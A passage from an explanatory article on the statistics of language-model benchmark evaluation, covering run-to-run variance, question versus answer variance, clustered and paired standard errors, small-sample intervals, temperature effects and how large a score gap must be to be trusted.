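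Those two sets of figures probably don't measure the same thing. The average cost listed for DeepSeek R1 is 2.7 cents, which matches its average answer of about 3,800 tokens at $7 per million. The large deviations therefore seem to describe single answers rather than complete runs. That would fit Moon's test, in which the cost of Claude's attempts at a single problem varied greatly. These differences largely average out over a whole benchmark, so an evaluator can usually predict the cost of a second run better than the cost of any one question.

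### Benchmark size

The *Jais 3* results show the effect of benchmark size most clearly, because one team ran the same six models on many benchmarks of very different sizes. The team changed only the seed between its three runs, and used greedy decoding for the language models that graded the answers to avoid adding sampling noise. Almost 90% of the results had a standard deviation below 1 point.

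The exceptions were mostly small benchmarks. A set of 100 questions about long collections of documents varied most, with an average standard deviation of 3.1 points and a maximum of 4.2. A set of 180 questions on Arab culture was next, with an average of 1.3 points. On benchmarks with more than ten thousand questions, such as ArabicMMLU, a collection of school and university exam questions, the average standard deviation was 0.2 points or less.

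These tests differed in more than size. Each long-document question comes with about 100,000 tokens of text and needs an answer that draws on several documents, and a harder task may well make a model less consistent. But the same pattern appears within a single subject in Hochlehnert's results. On AIME 2024, most models had standard deviations between 3 and 8 points. On MATH500, which has nearly 17 times as many problems, all but two models had standard deviations below 2 points.

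### Questions that the model sometimes gets right

Two studies from 2026 recorded which tasks had different results between runs. Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, asked models to write inputs for particle-physics software and used a program to mark each one as a pass or a fail. They ran ten models on their own workstation, five times each on 28 tasks. Of the 280 combinations of model and task, 231 (82.5%) had the same result in all five runs. The number of passes varied between runs with an average standard deviation of 0.94 tasks. One model passed three more tasks in its best run than in its worst.

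That variation is small next to the study's main result. Models passed 159 of 210 attempts when they filled in a structured form, against 21 when they wrote the software's own commands. But the variation is large enough to make the ranking uncertain. The leading model passed 20 tasks and the next two passed 19 each, and Singh and Vempati do not treat that order as meaningful. Llama 3.3 70B passed 14 tasks on their workstation and 16 through a hosted service. This does not show that the service is better, because the model passed anywhere from 13 to 16 tasks in five repeated runs on the workstation.

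A model's score can stay the same while its answers vary a good deal. Singh and Vempati gave a small Qwen model the same request 100 times, and every answer failed. In 58 answers, some of the physics was wrong or missing, while the other 42 failed only because of form or syntax. Because none passed, this request would have added nothing to the variation in the model's score.

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) reports much more instability in coding assistants. Its test has 16 programming scenarios, each with a second language model playing the user, once as neutral and once as irritable, for a total of 32 test points. The team chose GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, because they expected it to be unreliable on some tasks, and ran it five times on their own hardware. The table shows how often each test point passed its automatic checks, such as running the project's tests.

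| Passes in five runs | Test points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Half of the test points, 16 in all, passed on some runs and failed on others, yet the overall quality index, which runs from 0 to 100, had a mean of 67.28 and a standard deviation of only 0.94. The index is the average of six scores. One is the pass rate on these checks, and the other five come from a language model that reviews the whole session. If the 16 unstable points vary independently, the counts in the table imply a standard deviation of about 6 points for the pass rate alone. Averaging it with five steadier scores cuts its effect on the index to about a sixth. Podivilov and colleagues attribute 60.5% of the variance in the index to the pass rate. A developer can therefore conclude from the standard deviation of 0.94 that the index is stable, but can infer little about whether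 the assistant will finish the same job twice.

The share of unstable tasks was 17.5% for Singh and Vempati's ten models and 50% for GLM-5.1. This share depends on how well a test's difficulty matches the model's ability, since a model that fails or passes nearly every task looks consistent.

*ReasonBENCH* splits the variance in grades on individual questions into its sources. Differences between whole runs, in which a model does better or worse across the board, accounted for about 1%. Roughly three quarters came from factors such as the benchmark, the question and the system under test. About a quarter remained unexplained, and presumably consists mostly of individual answers that change from one run to the next. This suggests that a run scores well or badly mainly because more of the unstable questions happened to go one way.

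### Comparing the figures

The table below collects the main results. Points are percentage points of accuracy unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Questions | Runs | Temperature | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 30 | 10 | tuned for each model | 4.8 points for the starting model, 8.9 at most |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues, MATH500 | 500 | 3 | tuned for each model | 0.3 points for the starting model, under 2 for most |
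| Atil and colleagues | 100 to 282 | 10 | 0 | none given; best and worst runs up to 15 points apart |
| *ReasonBENCH* | 50 to 109 | 30 | 0.7 (1.0 for writing sonnets) | 4 points or more in 19 of about 120 combinations |
| *Jais 3*, long documents | 100 | 3 | developer's setting | 3.1 points on average, 4.2 at most |
| *Jais 3*, ArabicMMLU | about 14,000 | 3 | developer's setting | 0.2 points or less on average |
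| Singh and Vempati | 28 | 5 | each model's default | 0.94 tasks, or 3.4 points |
| Podivilov and colleagues | 32 | 5 | – | 0.94 points on a quality index |

The number 0.94 appears in two rows by coincidence. One is measured in tasks out of 28, each worth 3.6 points, and the other in points on an index that averages six scores.

The gap between the best and worst runs also can't be used as a standard deviation, because it tends to widen as an evaluator adds runs. Each new run is another chance of an extreme score. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap is typically about three standard deviations for ten runs and nearly four for twenty. By that rule, Atil's 15-point gap would correspond to a standard deviation of about 5. The rule is only rough here, because the team repeated two of its least stable tests 20 times and found that the scores did not follow a bell curve. The team gave no standard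 deviations for that reason.

A standard deviation estimated from three runs can easily be half the true value or nearly double it. The Jais 3 averages are more reliable than any single entry because they combine several models, but a standard deviation of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for another on the same benchmark is only weak evidence that their scores vary by different amounts.

The studies also differ in what they allow to vary. The Jais 3 team changed only the seed, while repeated runs through a commercial API also reflect any changes to the provider's servers between runs. Neither design captures differences between hosts. On the AgentLens leaderboard, GLM-5.1 averaged 67.3 over five runs on the leaderboard team's own hardware and scored 60.6 through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other hosts. The gap is about seven times the standard deviation of those five runs.

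## What the standard deviation across runs measures

The standard deviations in these studies measure how much a model's score varies when it answers the same questions again. The uncertainty about how it would score on other questions of the same kind is often several times larger.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose a model has a fixed chance, p, of answering a given question correctly. p might be 1 on an easy question, 0 on one it can't solve, and 0.6 on one it sometimes solves. The grade on each attempt is p plus a deviation that comes from luck. When p is 0.6, a right answer scores 1, which is 0.4 above p, and a wrong answer scores 0, which is 0.6 below. Over many attempts, these deviations average zero and their squares average 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, which equals p × (1 − p).

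Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind Anthropic's guide to evaluation statistics, uses this to split the variance of a grade (the square of its standard deviation) into two parts. The question variance is the variance of p across questions, and the answer variance is the average of p × (1 − p) over all questions. The two add up to the total variance because the lucky and unlucky deviations average zero on every question, whatever its p, and so have no correlation with p. Statisticians call this the law of total variance.

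If the model answers each question K times, p stays the same but luck partly averages out, which divides the answer variance by K. Averaging over N independent questions divides everything by N:

variance of the score = (question variance + answer variance / K) / N

The square root of this is the standard error. Adding questions shrinks both terms, while adding runs shrinks only the answer variance.

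Repeated runs use the same questions, so every p stays the same and scores differ only by chance. The variance between the scores of complete runs is therefore the answer variance divided by N, and question variance doesn't affect it. Wang (2025) derives this in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and gives an extreme case in which two models take the same 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and each would repeat its own answers exactly in every run, so the standard deviation across runs is zero for both. But a different set of 100 questions would typically change a score of about 50 by five points, so a two-question lead is almost no evidence about which model is better.

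### A worked example

Suppose Model A is run five times on a 500-question benchmark and scores 71.2%, 72.6%, 70.8%, 72.0% and 71.4%. The mean is 71.6% and the standard deviation across runs is 0.71 points, so the standard error of the mean on these 500 questions is 0.71 / √5, or 0.32 points.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of both variances. As a fraction, 0.71 points is 0.0071, and its square, 0.00005, is the answer variance divided by 500, so the answer variance is 0.025. The total variance of a right-or-wrong grade depends only on the average accuracy, which is 0.716 here, so the total variance is 0.716 × 0.284 = 0.203. Subtracting 0.025 leaves a question variance of 0.178.

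The formula gives (0.178 + 0.025 / 5) / 500 = 0.00037, and the square root is 0.019. With question variance included, the standard error is 1.9 points, six times the figure from the runs alone.

An imaginary benchmark that fits these numbers exactly has 333 questions that Model A always gets right, 117 that it always gets wrong and 50 on which it has an even chance. It averages 333 + 25 = 358 correct, or 71.6%. Only the results on the 50 uncertain questions can change between runs, and they give the score a standard deviation of about 3.5 questions, or 0.71 points. The results on the other 450 are the same in every run, but a different set of 500 questions could contain more that the model always gets right or more that it always gets wrong. With that variation included, the standard error is 2.0 points for a single run and 1.9 for the average of a thousand runs.

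Real results can look much like this. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write programs for 99 recent problems from the coding-practice site LeetCode, with five runs at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. For the typical model, answer variance made up only 6.4% of the variance of its five-run average. The share can be much higher, as in a textbook case that Miller works through, where p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the answer variance is 1/6, twice the question variance of 1/12.

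On a right-or-wrong test, two models with the same accuracy have the same total variance, so less answer variance means more question variance. In a NIST example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, models averaged roughly 83% on both a task about reading small tables and one about spotting invalid logic. They answered each table question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to another. The table score would vary less across repeated runs and so look more certain, although scores from a single run on the same number of new questions would be about equally uncertain for both tasks.

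### Which accuracy the error bar describes

Both standard errors for Model A are correct. The 0.32 applies to its accuracy on these 500 questions (benchmark accuracy), and the 1.9 applies to its accuracy on questions like these (generalized accuracy). The 95% interval for benchmark accuracy is 70.7% to 72.5%, using a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The interval for generalized accuracy is about 67.8% to 75.4%.

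Sometimes only the fixed questions matter. Wang's examples are a list of important open problems in mathematics and a driving-theory test with public questions. The fixed questions are also enough to check whether a host still serves the same model as last month. But people who compare models usually care about an ability, and the benchmark is a sample of it.

The main objection to the wider interval is that few benchmarks are random samples. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems on the site. They call the idea of a larger population an idealisation and report both kinds of interval. The 1.9 is therefore the uncertainty we would have if the questions were a random sample. If the benchmark over-represents some type of question, the true error could be larger, and we could not detect this from the scores.

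Published work often reports only run-to-run variation where readers would expect the uncertainty from the choice of questions to be included too. According to Wang, Terminal-Bench, a test of how well models work in a command-line interface, based its confidence intervals on run-to-run variation alone. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), a study of how models reason, repeated each evaluation eight times and found standard deviations below 5 points on AIME, below 2 on GPQA and below 0.5 on its other benchmarks. It concludes that its results are statistically reliable because the gains were much larger than these deviations. This is good evidence that the method helped on the questions tested. How much it would help on new ones is less certain, especially on AIME, where having only 30 problems can leave a standard error of up to 9 points in a single model's generalized accuracy. The uncertainty in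 a gain is usually smaller, because much of the question variance cancels when two models answer the same questions.

Even the wider interval applies only if the rest of the test stays the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds prompt wording as a third source of random variation, which evaluators can average out by using several equivalent prompts. It treats temperature and the scoring method as fixed choices. Averaging within one set-up does not remove their effect, so the paper recommends reporting how much the score changes when they change.

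### How precise is a standard deviation from five runs?

Model A's standard deviation of 0.71 points is an estimate from five runs. If run scores follow a bell curve, then four (the number of runs minus one) times the squared estimate, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution and falls between 0.48 and 11.14 in 95% of cases. Solving for the true standard deviation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.0 points.

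The upper end is about as large as it could be. If the model had a 71.6% chance of answering each of the 500 questions correctly, the standard deviation across runs would be 2.0. The five scores alone could therefore come from a model that is stable on nearly every question or from one that is unstable on all of them. Twenty runs with the same scatter would narrow the range to about 0.5 to 1.0.

Anyone who kept the individual grades can get a better estimate without running the model again. If the model got a question right on four of five runs, the estimated answer variance for that question is 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.2, where the factor 5/4 corrects for the small number of runs. Averaging over all 500 questions combines 500 such estimates, whereas the run totals give only one. Wang simulated 100 questions with five coin-flip answers each and estimated the answer variance both ways. The estimate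 from run totals had about 500 times the variance of the one from individual questions, so its typical error was about 22 times as large.

The better method, which estimates run-to-run variation from the grades on individual questions, assumes that luck on one question is independent of luck on another. A fault at a hosted service that affects a whole run would break this assumption and make the run totals vary more than estimated. A large gap between this estimate and the one from the run totals is therefore a reason to look for such a fault, though with five runs only a serious one would show.

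### Counting repeated answers as new questions

Five runs of 500 questions give 2,500 grades, but these are not 2,500 independent observations, because each question is graded five times. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of √(0.203 / 2,500), or 0.90 points.

| Method for Model A | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between the five runs | 0.71 points / √5 | 0.32 points |
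| All 2,500 grades pooled | √(0.203 / 2,500) | 0.90 points |
| 500 question averages | √(0.183 / 500) | 1.9 points |

The pooled figure is nearly three times too large for benchmark accuracy, because it counts lasting differences in difficulty between questions as chance variation. For generalized accuracy it is less than half the correct size, because a fifth answer to a question gives little information about other questions. Zhou and colleagues found the same two errors in real results, where the typical pooled interval was 1.96 times too wide for the fixed problems and 2.05 times too narrow for new ones.

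*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, calls this mistake pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements of one thing as if they were measurements of several. The remedy is to average the answers to each question, then calculate the standard error from those averages. For Model A this gives 1.9 points, without estimating the two variances separately.

### Questions that come in groups

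The same mistake can happen with the questions. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests include the same problem in several languages. If a passage confuses the model, it may get all of that passage's questions wrong, so the answers are not independent. In an extreme case, Model A's 500 questions might come from 50 passages with ten questions each, and the model might always get all ten right or all ten wrong. The benchmark would then contain only 50 independent observations, and the standard error would be about 6 points.

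Most cases fall in between, and clustered standard errors adjust for how alike the results within each group are. For every pair of questions in the same group, the evaluator multiplies the two results' differences from the average score. The product is positive when both results are on the same side of the average and negative when they are on opposite sides. Adding these products, divided by N², to the ordinary variance gives the clustered variance. If results within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error barely changes.

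Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
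| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

NIST fits a statistical model that includes an effect for each question. Its intervals for generalized accuracy are narrower than those from simple averages but rest on more assumptions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares such models with Miller's formula when they include an effect for each group of questions, such as those about the same passage. The two agree if questions are equally alike within every group. If questions are nearly interchangeable in some groups but not in others, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the simplest fitted model only approximates it.

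Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by testing a small Qwen mathematics model on 1,000 draws of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic. This test fills templates of school word problems with different details. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the model's score on the whole pool only 51% of the time.

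The effect was much smaller for SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix 500 real software problems from 12 projects. Scores on sets of 40 random tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 for sets of 20 tasks from each of two projects. For a typical system, the project explained only about 3% of the variance in results, so tasks from the same project are nearly independent.

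Clustered standard errors need a fair number of groups to work. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole groups, and its 95% intervals covered the target 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two software projects. With one project they never did, because the variation between groups can't be estimated from a single group. Qiu instead estimated that variation from other results on the same benchmark and widened the ordinary intervals to match, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%.

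### Small benchmarks

The usual interval, called the normal approximation, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. On small benchmarks it can go past 100%, as it did for the five-question toy benchmark. For GPT-5.6 Terra's 28 out of 30 on AIME, it runs from 84.4% to 102.3%. If the model had solved all 30, the estimated standard error would have been zero and the interval would have contained only 100%.

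Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions for which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed grades, also fell short of 95%.

The standard error is calculated from the observed score, so a model that gets a lucky 30 out of 30 has the smallest standard error when its interval should reach furthest down. The Wilson interval instead uses the standard error that each possible true accuracy would produce. It contains every accuracy for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors. For 28 out of 30, this gives 78.7% to 98.2%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains that this is close to adding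 two right and two wrong answers to the data before calculating the interval, which pulls its middle towards 50%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Bayesian calculation starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates this with the observed grades. For Terra, it gives 78.6% to 98.0%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Unlike the Wilson interval, the Bayesian interval has a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy, provided that we accept the starting assumption.

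For grouped questions, the team let each group have its own accuracy, scattered around an overall one. Of the methods they tried, only this Bayesian version had the right coverage at every size. They knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian alternative, but Anglin has since found in simulations that ordinary formulas can work on grouped data with two corrections, one that reduces the number of observations to an effective number and another that widens the interval when there are few groups.

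People usually object to Bayesian methods because of the starting assumption. When Bowyer's team simulated models whose accuracies clustered in a narrow range, a uniform starting assumption made the intervals too wide, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. The team accepts that the normal approximation is fine for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but argues that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large benchmarks, so evaluators need not decide how many questions are enough. With 500 questions, the choice matters little for Model A. For one run with 358 correct answers, the Wilson and normal intervals differ by less than 0.2 points at either end.

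### Lowering the temperature

Miller's paper explains why Anthropic's guide advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variation. The advice doesn't apply when studying the model at the lower temperature. Suppose a true-or-false test needs only one token per answer, and at temperature 1 the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The question variance is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so it always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong otherwise. The answer variance falls to zero, but the question variance rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged.

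In this example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduces the standard deviation across runs to zero. The standard error of a single run stays the same, and repeating the run no longer reduces it. With 500 questions and five runs, the standard error of the average score is 1.5 points at temperature 1 and 2.2 at temperature 0. Wang saw a similar shift in results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise in comparisons between models came from randomness in the answers, and at 0.2 most came from the choice of questions, but the total was about the same.

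Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. In Miller's other example, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly across questions from 1/3 to 1. At temperature 0, the model always answers three quarters of the questions correctly, so the expected score rises from 67% to 75%. The question variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

Changing the temperature can shift the average score by much more than the standard deviation between seeds. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested whether models can write out a nested expression as text and recover it. Microsoft's Phi-4 succeeded 35.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 13.9% at temperature 1, while the standard deviation between seeds was below 1.5 points at every setting. Greedy decoding can also make a model look worse. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*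 (2026), greedy and sampled scores for versions of a small DeepSeek reasoning model differed by 12 to 18 points because greedy decoding led to endless repetition. For a Qwen mathematics model, the average scores from the two methods were never more than 1.7 points apart.

Greedy decoding is still a reasonable choice if its results agree with those from sampling, because it is easier to reproduce. *EVALOOOP* (2025) used it for that reason when testing how many rounds of writing and summarising code 13 models could sustain. The averages were 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling.

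*Entropy Regularization* (2026) makes a stronger argument for greedy decoding when comparing training methods. Some training makes a model more confident, concentrating its probability on fewer tokens. Sampling from that model at a temperature of 0.8 is much like sampling from the original at a lower temperature. A higher score might only reflect this, in which case the original model could match it at a lower temperature. Greedy decoding avoids the problem because rescaling the probabilities never changes which token is most likely.

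For multiple-choice tests, Miller suggests removing the answer variance without these side effects by using the probability the model gives to the correct option as the grade. If that probability is 60%, the question scores 0.6. In his first true-or-false example, this reduces the variance per question from 1/4 to 1/12, as low as an unlimited number of runs at temperature 1 could make it. Grading the most probable option right or wrong, as many evaluation programs do, would leave the variance at 1/4. The method doesn't work when the model has to reason in writing before it answers, and for those tests Miller recommends several runs at the normal temperature.

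## When a small difference in accuracy can be trusted

Chance variation in both scores affects the gap between two benchmark results. How far a small lead can be trusted depends on how much of that variation the two models share, and on whether the claim is about the questions in the benchmark or questions like them.

### The standard error of a difference

Suppose Model B takes the same 500-question benchmark as Model A, also five times, and scores 72.2%, 72.6%, 72.8%, 73.4% and 74.0%. Its mean is 73.0%, which is 1.4 points above Model A's 71.6%, and its standard deviation across runs is again 0.71 points.

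If the two models had answered different questions, the errors in their scores would be independent, and the variances of independent errors add up:

standard error of the difference = √(standard error of A² + standard error of B²)

For generalized accuracy, each model's score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.7 points. Miller calls this calculation the unpaired analysis. It is the only option when two developers publish scores from different samples of questions.

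Models A and B answered the same questions, though. Wang gives the example of two exams. If one model takes this year's exam and another takes last year's, the second may score higher only because last year's questions were easier. If both take the same exam, easy questions raise both scores and have little effect on the gap. A paired comparison makes use of this by calculating the difference between the two models on each question and then the standard error of those differences. Their variance is the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance, which is large when the models find the same questions hard. Only the lasting success rates can go up and down together, because luck in one model's answer has no connection with luck in the other's. With K runs of each model on N questions, this gives:

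variance of the difference = (paired question variance + answer variance of A / K + answer variance of B / K) / N

The paired question variance is the variance, across questions, of the gap between the two models' success rates. Suppose those rates have a correlation of 0.8. The question variance is 0.178 for Model A and 0.172 for Model B, so the paired question variance is 0.178 + 0.172 − 2 × 0.8 × √(0.178 × 0.172) = 0.070. Adding 0.025 / 5 for each model gives 0.080. The paired standard error is then √(0.080 / 500) = 0.0127, or 1.27 points, which is less than half the unpaired one.

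With right-or-wrong grades from one run of each model, counting disagreements gives nearly the same answer. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the gap. In a typical pair of runs, Models A and B would disagree on about 60 questions. Say B alone is right on 34 of them and A alone on 27, which puts B seven questions, or 1.4 points, ahead. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and the lead would typically differ from zero by √61, or about eight questions, so chance alone could easily produce a lead of seven. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses this count.

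We have to pair the results by question, because Model A's first run has no connection with Model B's first run. If we instead sort both models' scores and subtract them in order, all five differences are exactly 1.4 points, which wrongly suggests that there is no uncertainty. The same problem appeared in *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to choose models for business software. Matching runs by position gave five identical differences of 2.86 points, while other ways of matching the same runs gave differences that varied by up to 5.71 points.

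### These questions or questions like them

On the 500 fixed questions, each model's mean has a standard error of 0.32 points. The difference between the means therefore has a standard error of 0.45 points, and Model B's lead is about three times that. For questions of this kind in general, the standard error is larger, and the lead is only about equal to it.

| Claim | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | 95% interval for the gap |
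|---|---|---|---|
| B is better on these 500 questions | 0.45 points | 3.1 | 0.4 to 2.4 points |
| B is better on questions like these (paired) | 1.27 points | 1.1 | −1.1 to 3.9 points |
| B is better on questions like these (unpaired) | 2.7 points | 0.5 | −3.9 to 6.7 points |

The first two rows are both correct. Model B is very probably better on this benchmark, but another 500 questions could easily put Model A ahead. An evaluator who reports that "Model B beats Model A" therefore has to say whether the data support that claim only for this benchmark or also for other questions.

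*DecoyCount* (2026), a test of visual reasoning in counting tasks, takes more care over run-to-run variation than most papers. Its team ran every model three times under each of several conditions and found a typical standard deviation across runs of 0.70 points. They multiplied this by √2, because both models' scores vary, and by 1.96 to get a threshold of 1.93 points. They describe any smaller gap between two single runs as flat. The threshold applies only to the questions in the test.

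Run-to-run variation also differs widely between models, which the pooled figure does not show. The standard deviation was 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition and 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another. Using these values instead would give thresholds of about 0.5 and 6.8 points. Each standard deviation comes from only three runs, so the team preferred the pooled value, but they also warn against judging Kimi K3 on a single run.

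### The minimum detectable difference

A conventional significance test treats a gap as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall below that threshold about half the time. For the test to detect the gap 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. For Models A and B, this minimum detectable difference is 2.80 × 1.27, or about 3.5 points. If B's true lead is 1.4 points, an evaluation of this size would detect it only about one time in five.

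Miller turns the calculation around to find how many questions an evaluation needs:

N = 2.80² × (paired question variance + answer variance of A / K + answer variance of B / K) / gap²

Miller's example assumes no answer variance, a paired question variance of 1/9 and a 3-point gap to detect. The formula gives 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 seems to be a mistake. Miller assumes that each model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. That gives a variance of 1/12, for which 727 questions are enough. A variance of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. His advice is still reasonable, since the correlation between models is often below 0.5.

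Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed, because the formula squares the gap. Detecting a true gap of 1.4 points between Models A and B would take about 3,200 questions instead of 500.

When the number of questions is fixed, the same formula gives the minimum detectable difference. In Miller's example, which assumes 198 questions (the size of GPQA Diamond) and an answer variance of 1/6 for each model, asking every question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

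*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied this test to a public leaderboard of open models. It compared each pair of five models on four benchmarks, for 40 comparisons in total, and counted a gap as resolved if the benchmark had enough questions to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time.

| Gap between the two models | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 point | 3 | 3 |
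| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 |
| over 15 points | 6 | 0 |

A gap can pass a significance test even when the benchmark is too small to detect it reliably. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 questions, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B were 0.46 points apart. One version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05, and another gave 0.054. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good. When a gap is right at the cutoff, the benchmark has only about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size reliably.

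The number of questions needed to detect a gap between two models depends on how correlated their grades are, as well as on the size of the gap. Kotawala also compared adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 difficult multiple-choice questions. The second and third models were 1.73 points apart and their grades had a correlation of 0.93, so 778 questions would have been enough to detect the gap. The fifth and sixth were 1.88 points apart, but the correlation was only 0.45, so detecting the gap would have taken 5,786 questions.

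The grouping of questions can matter even more. The fourth-ranked model led the fifth by 6.6 points, a gap that 432 independent questions would be enough to detect. But most of that lead came from particular subjects. If we treat the benchmark's 14 subjects as a random sample of possible subjects, the number of questions needed rises to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. With only 14 subjects, this estimate is imprecise, and benchmark designers usually choose subjects rather than draw them at random, so 13,621 is probably at the pessimistic end of the range. Still, the lead might not carry over to a test with a different mix of subjects.

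### What 100,000 comparisons show

Calculating a paired standard error requires each model's grade on every question, and most published tables don't include those grades. Wang calculated paired standard errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. With one answer per question, the paired standard error of the gap was about the same as the standard error of one model's score, √(p × (1 − p) / N), where p is now the model's accuracy. An unpaired comparison would make it 1.4 times as large. With this rule of thumb, a reader can check a published gap knowing only the accuracy and the number of questions. For Model A the rule gives 2.0 points, so a gap would need to be nearly 4 points to be significant. The paired standard error for Models A and B with one run each is 1.55 points, so the rule sets that threshold too high here.

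Wang offers a partial explanation. If two similar models had the same success rate on every question, question variance would cancel out of the difference between their scores, leaving only answer variance. If those success rates also followed a particular U-shaped curve, with most close to 0 or 1, answer variance would be half of each model's total variance. The two halves would then add up to the variance of one model's grades. The theory doesn't fully explain why the rule also held in some low-temperature tests, where question variance was the larger part.

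The rule is less accurate for closely related models, such as two versions of one model from the same training run. It is exact when the correlation between two models' grades is 0.5. At 0.93, the correlation between the second- and third-ranked models on MMLU-Pro, the true standard error is little more than a third of the rule's estimate. Wang also found that the rule fails on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing. He studied only tests whose questions have correct answers and did not adjust for grouped questions.

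Wang's other main finding is that answer variance usually exceeds question variance in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from randomness in the answers. Repeated runs therefore help more when comparing models than when estimating one model's generalized accuracy. Wang illustrates this with models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

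| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaging many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaging many answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

These are the gaps an evaluator would have to observe. The minimum detectable differences are about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 15 points in the first row.

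Models A and B are an exception. With one run each, their paired question variance is 0.070 and their combined answer variance is 0.050, because the example makes both models unusually steady. Wang's theory would predict a standard deviation across runs of 1.4 points, twice their actual value. Averaging five runs of each model cuts the standard error of the gap from 1.55 to 1.27 points, and unlimited runs would only cut it to 1.18. Real models can be this steady, especially at low temperatures, so it is safer to measure the two variances than to assume that averaging will help.

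Averaging can also reveal gaps that hardly matter. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, with one right 60% of the time on each question and the other 61%. With one answer per question, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points. With enough answers, the one-point gap becomes statistically certain. But if the evaluator took each model's majority answer over many attempts, both would score 100%.

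### Shortcuts for judging a gap

Two 95% intervals that don't overlap indicate a significant difference, but overlapping intervals don't rule one out. On the 500 fixed questions, Model A's interval is 70.7% to 72.5% and Model B's is 72.1% to 73.9%. These overlap, yet the difference is significant, with a p-value of about 0.014. Cumming (2008) showed in *Inference by eye* that two independent intervals can overlap by about half of one arm (the distance from the mean to the end of the bar) before the p-value reaches 0.05. According to Giles (2017), requiring 95% intervals not to overlap amounts to a test at roughly the 0.5% level, ten times stricter than people usually intend, while using 84% intervals would come close to a 5% test.

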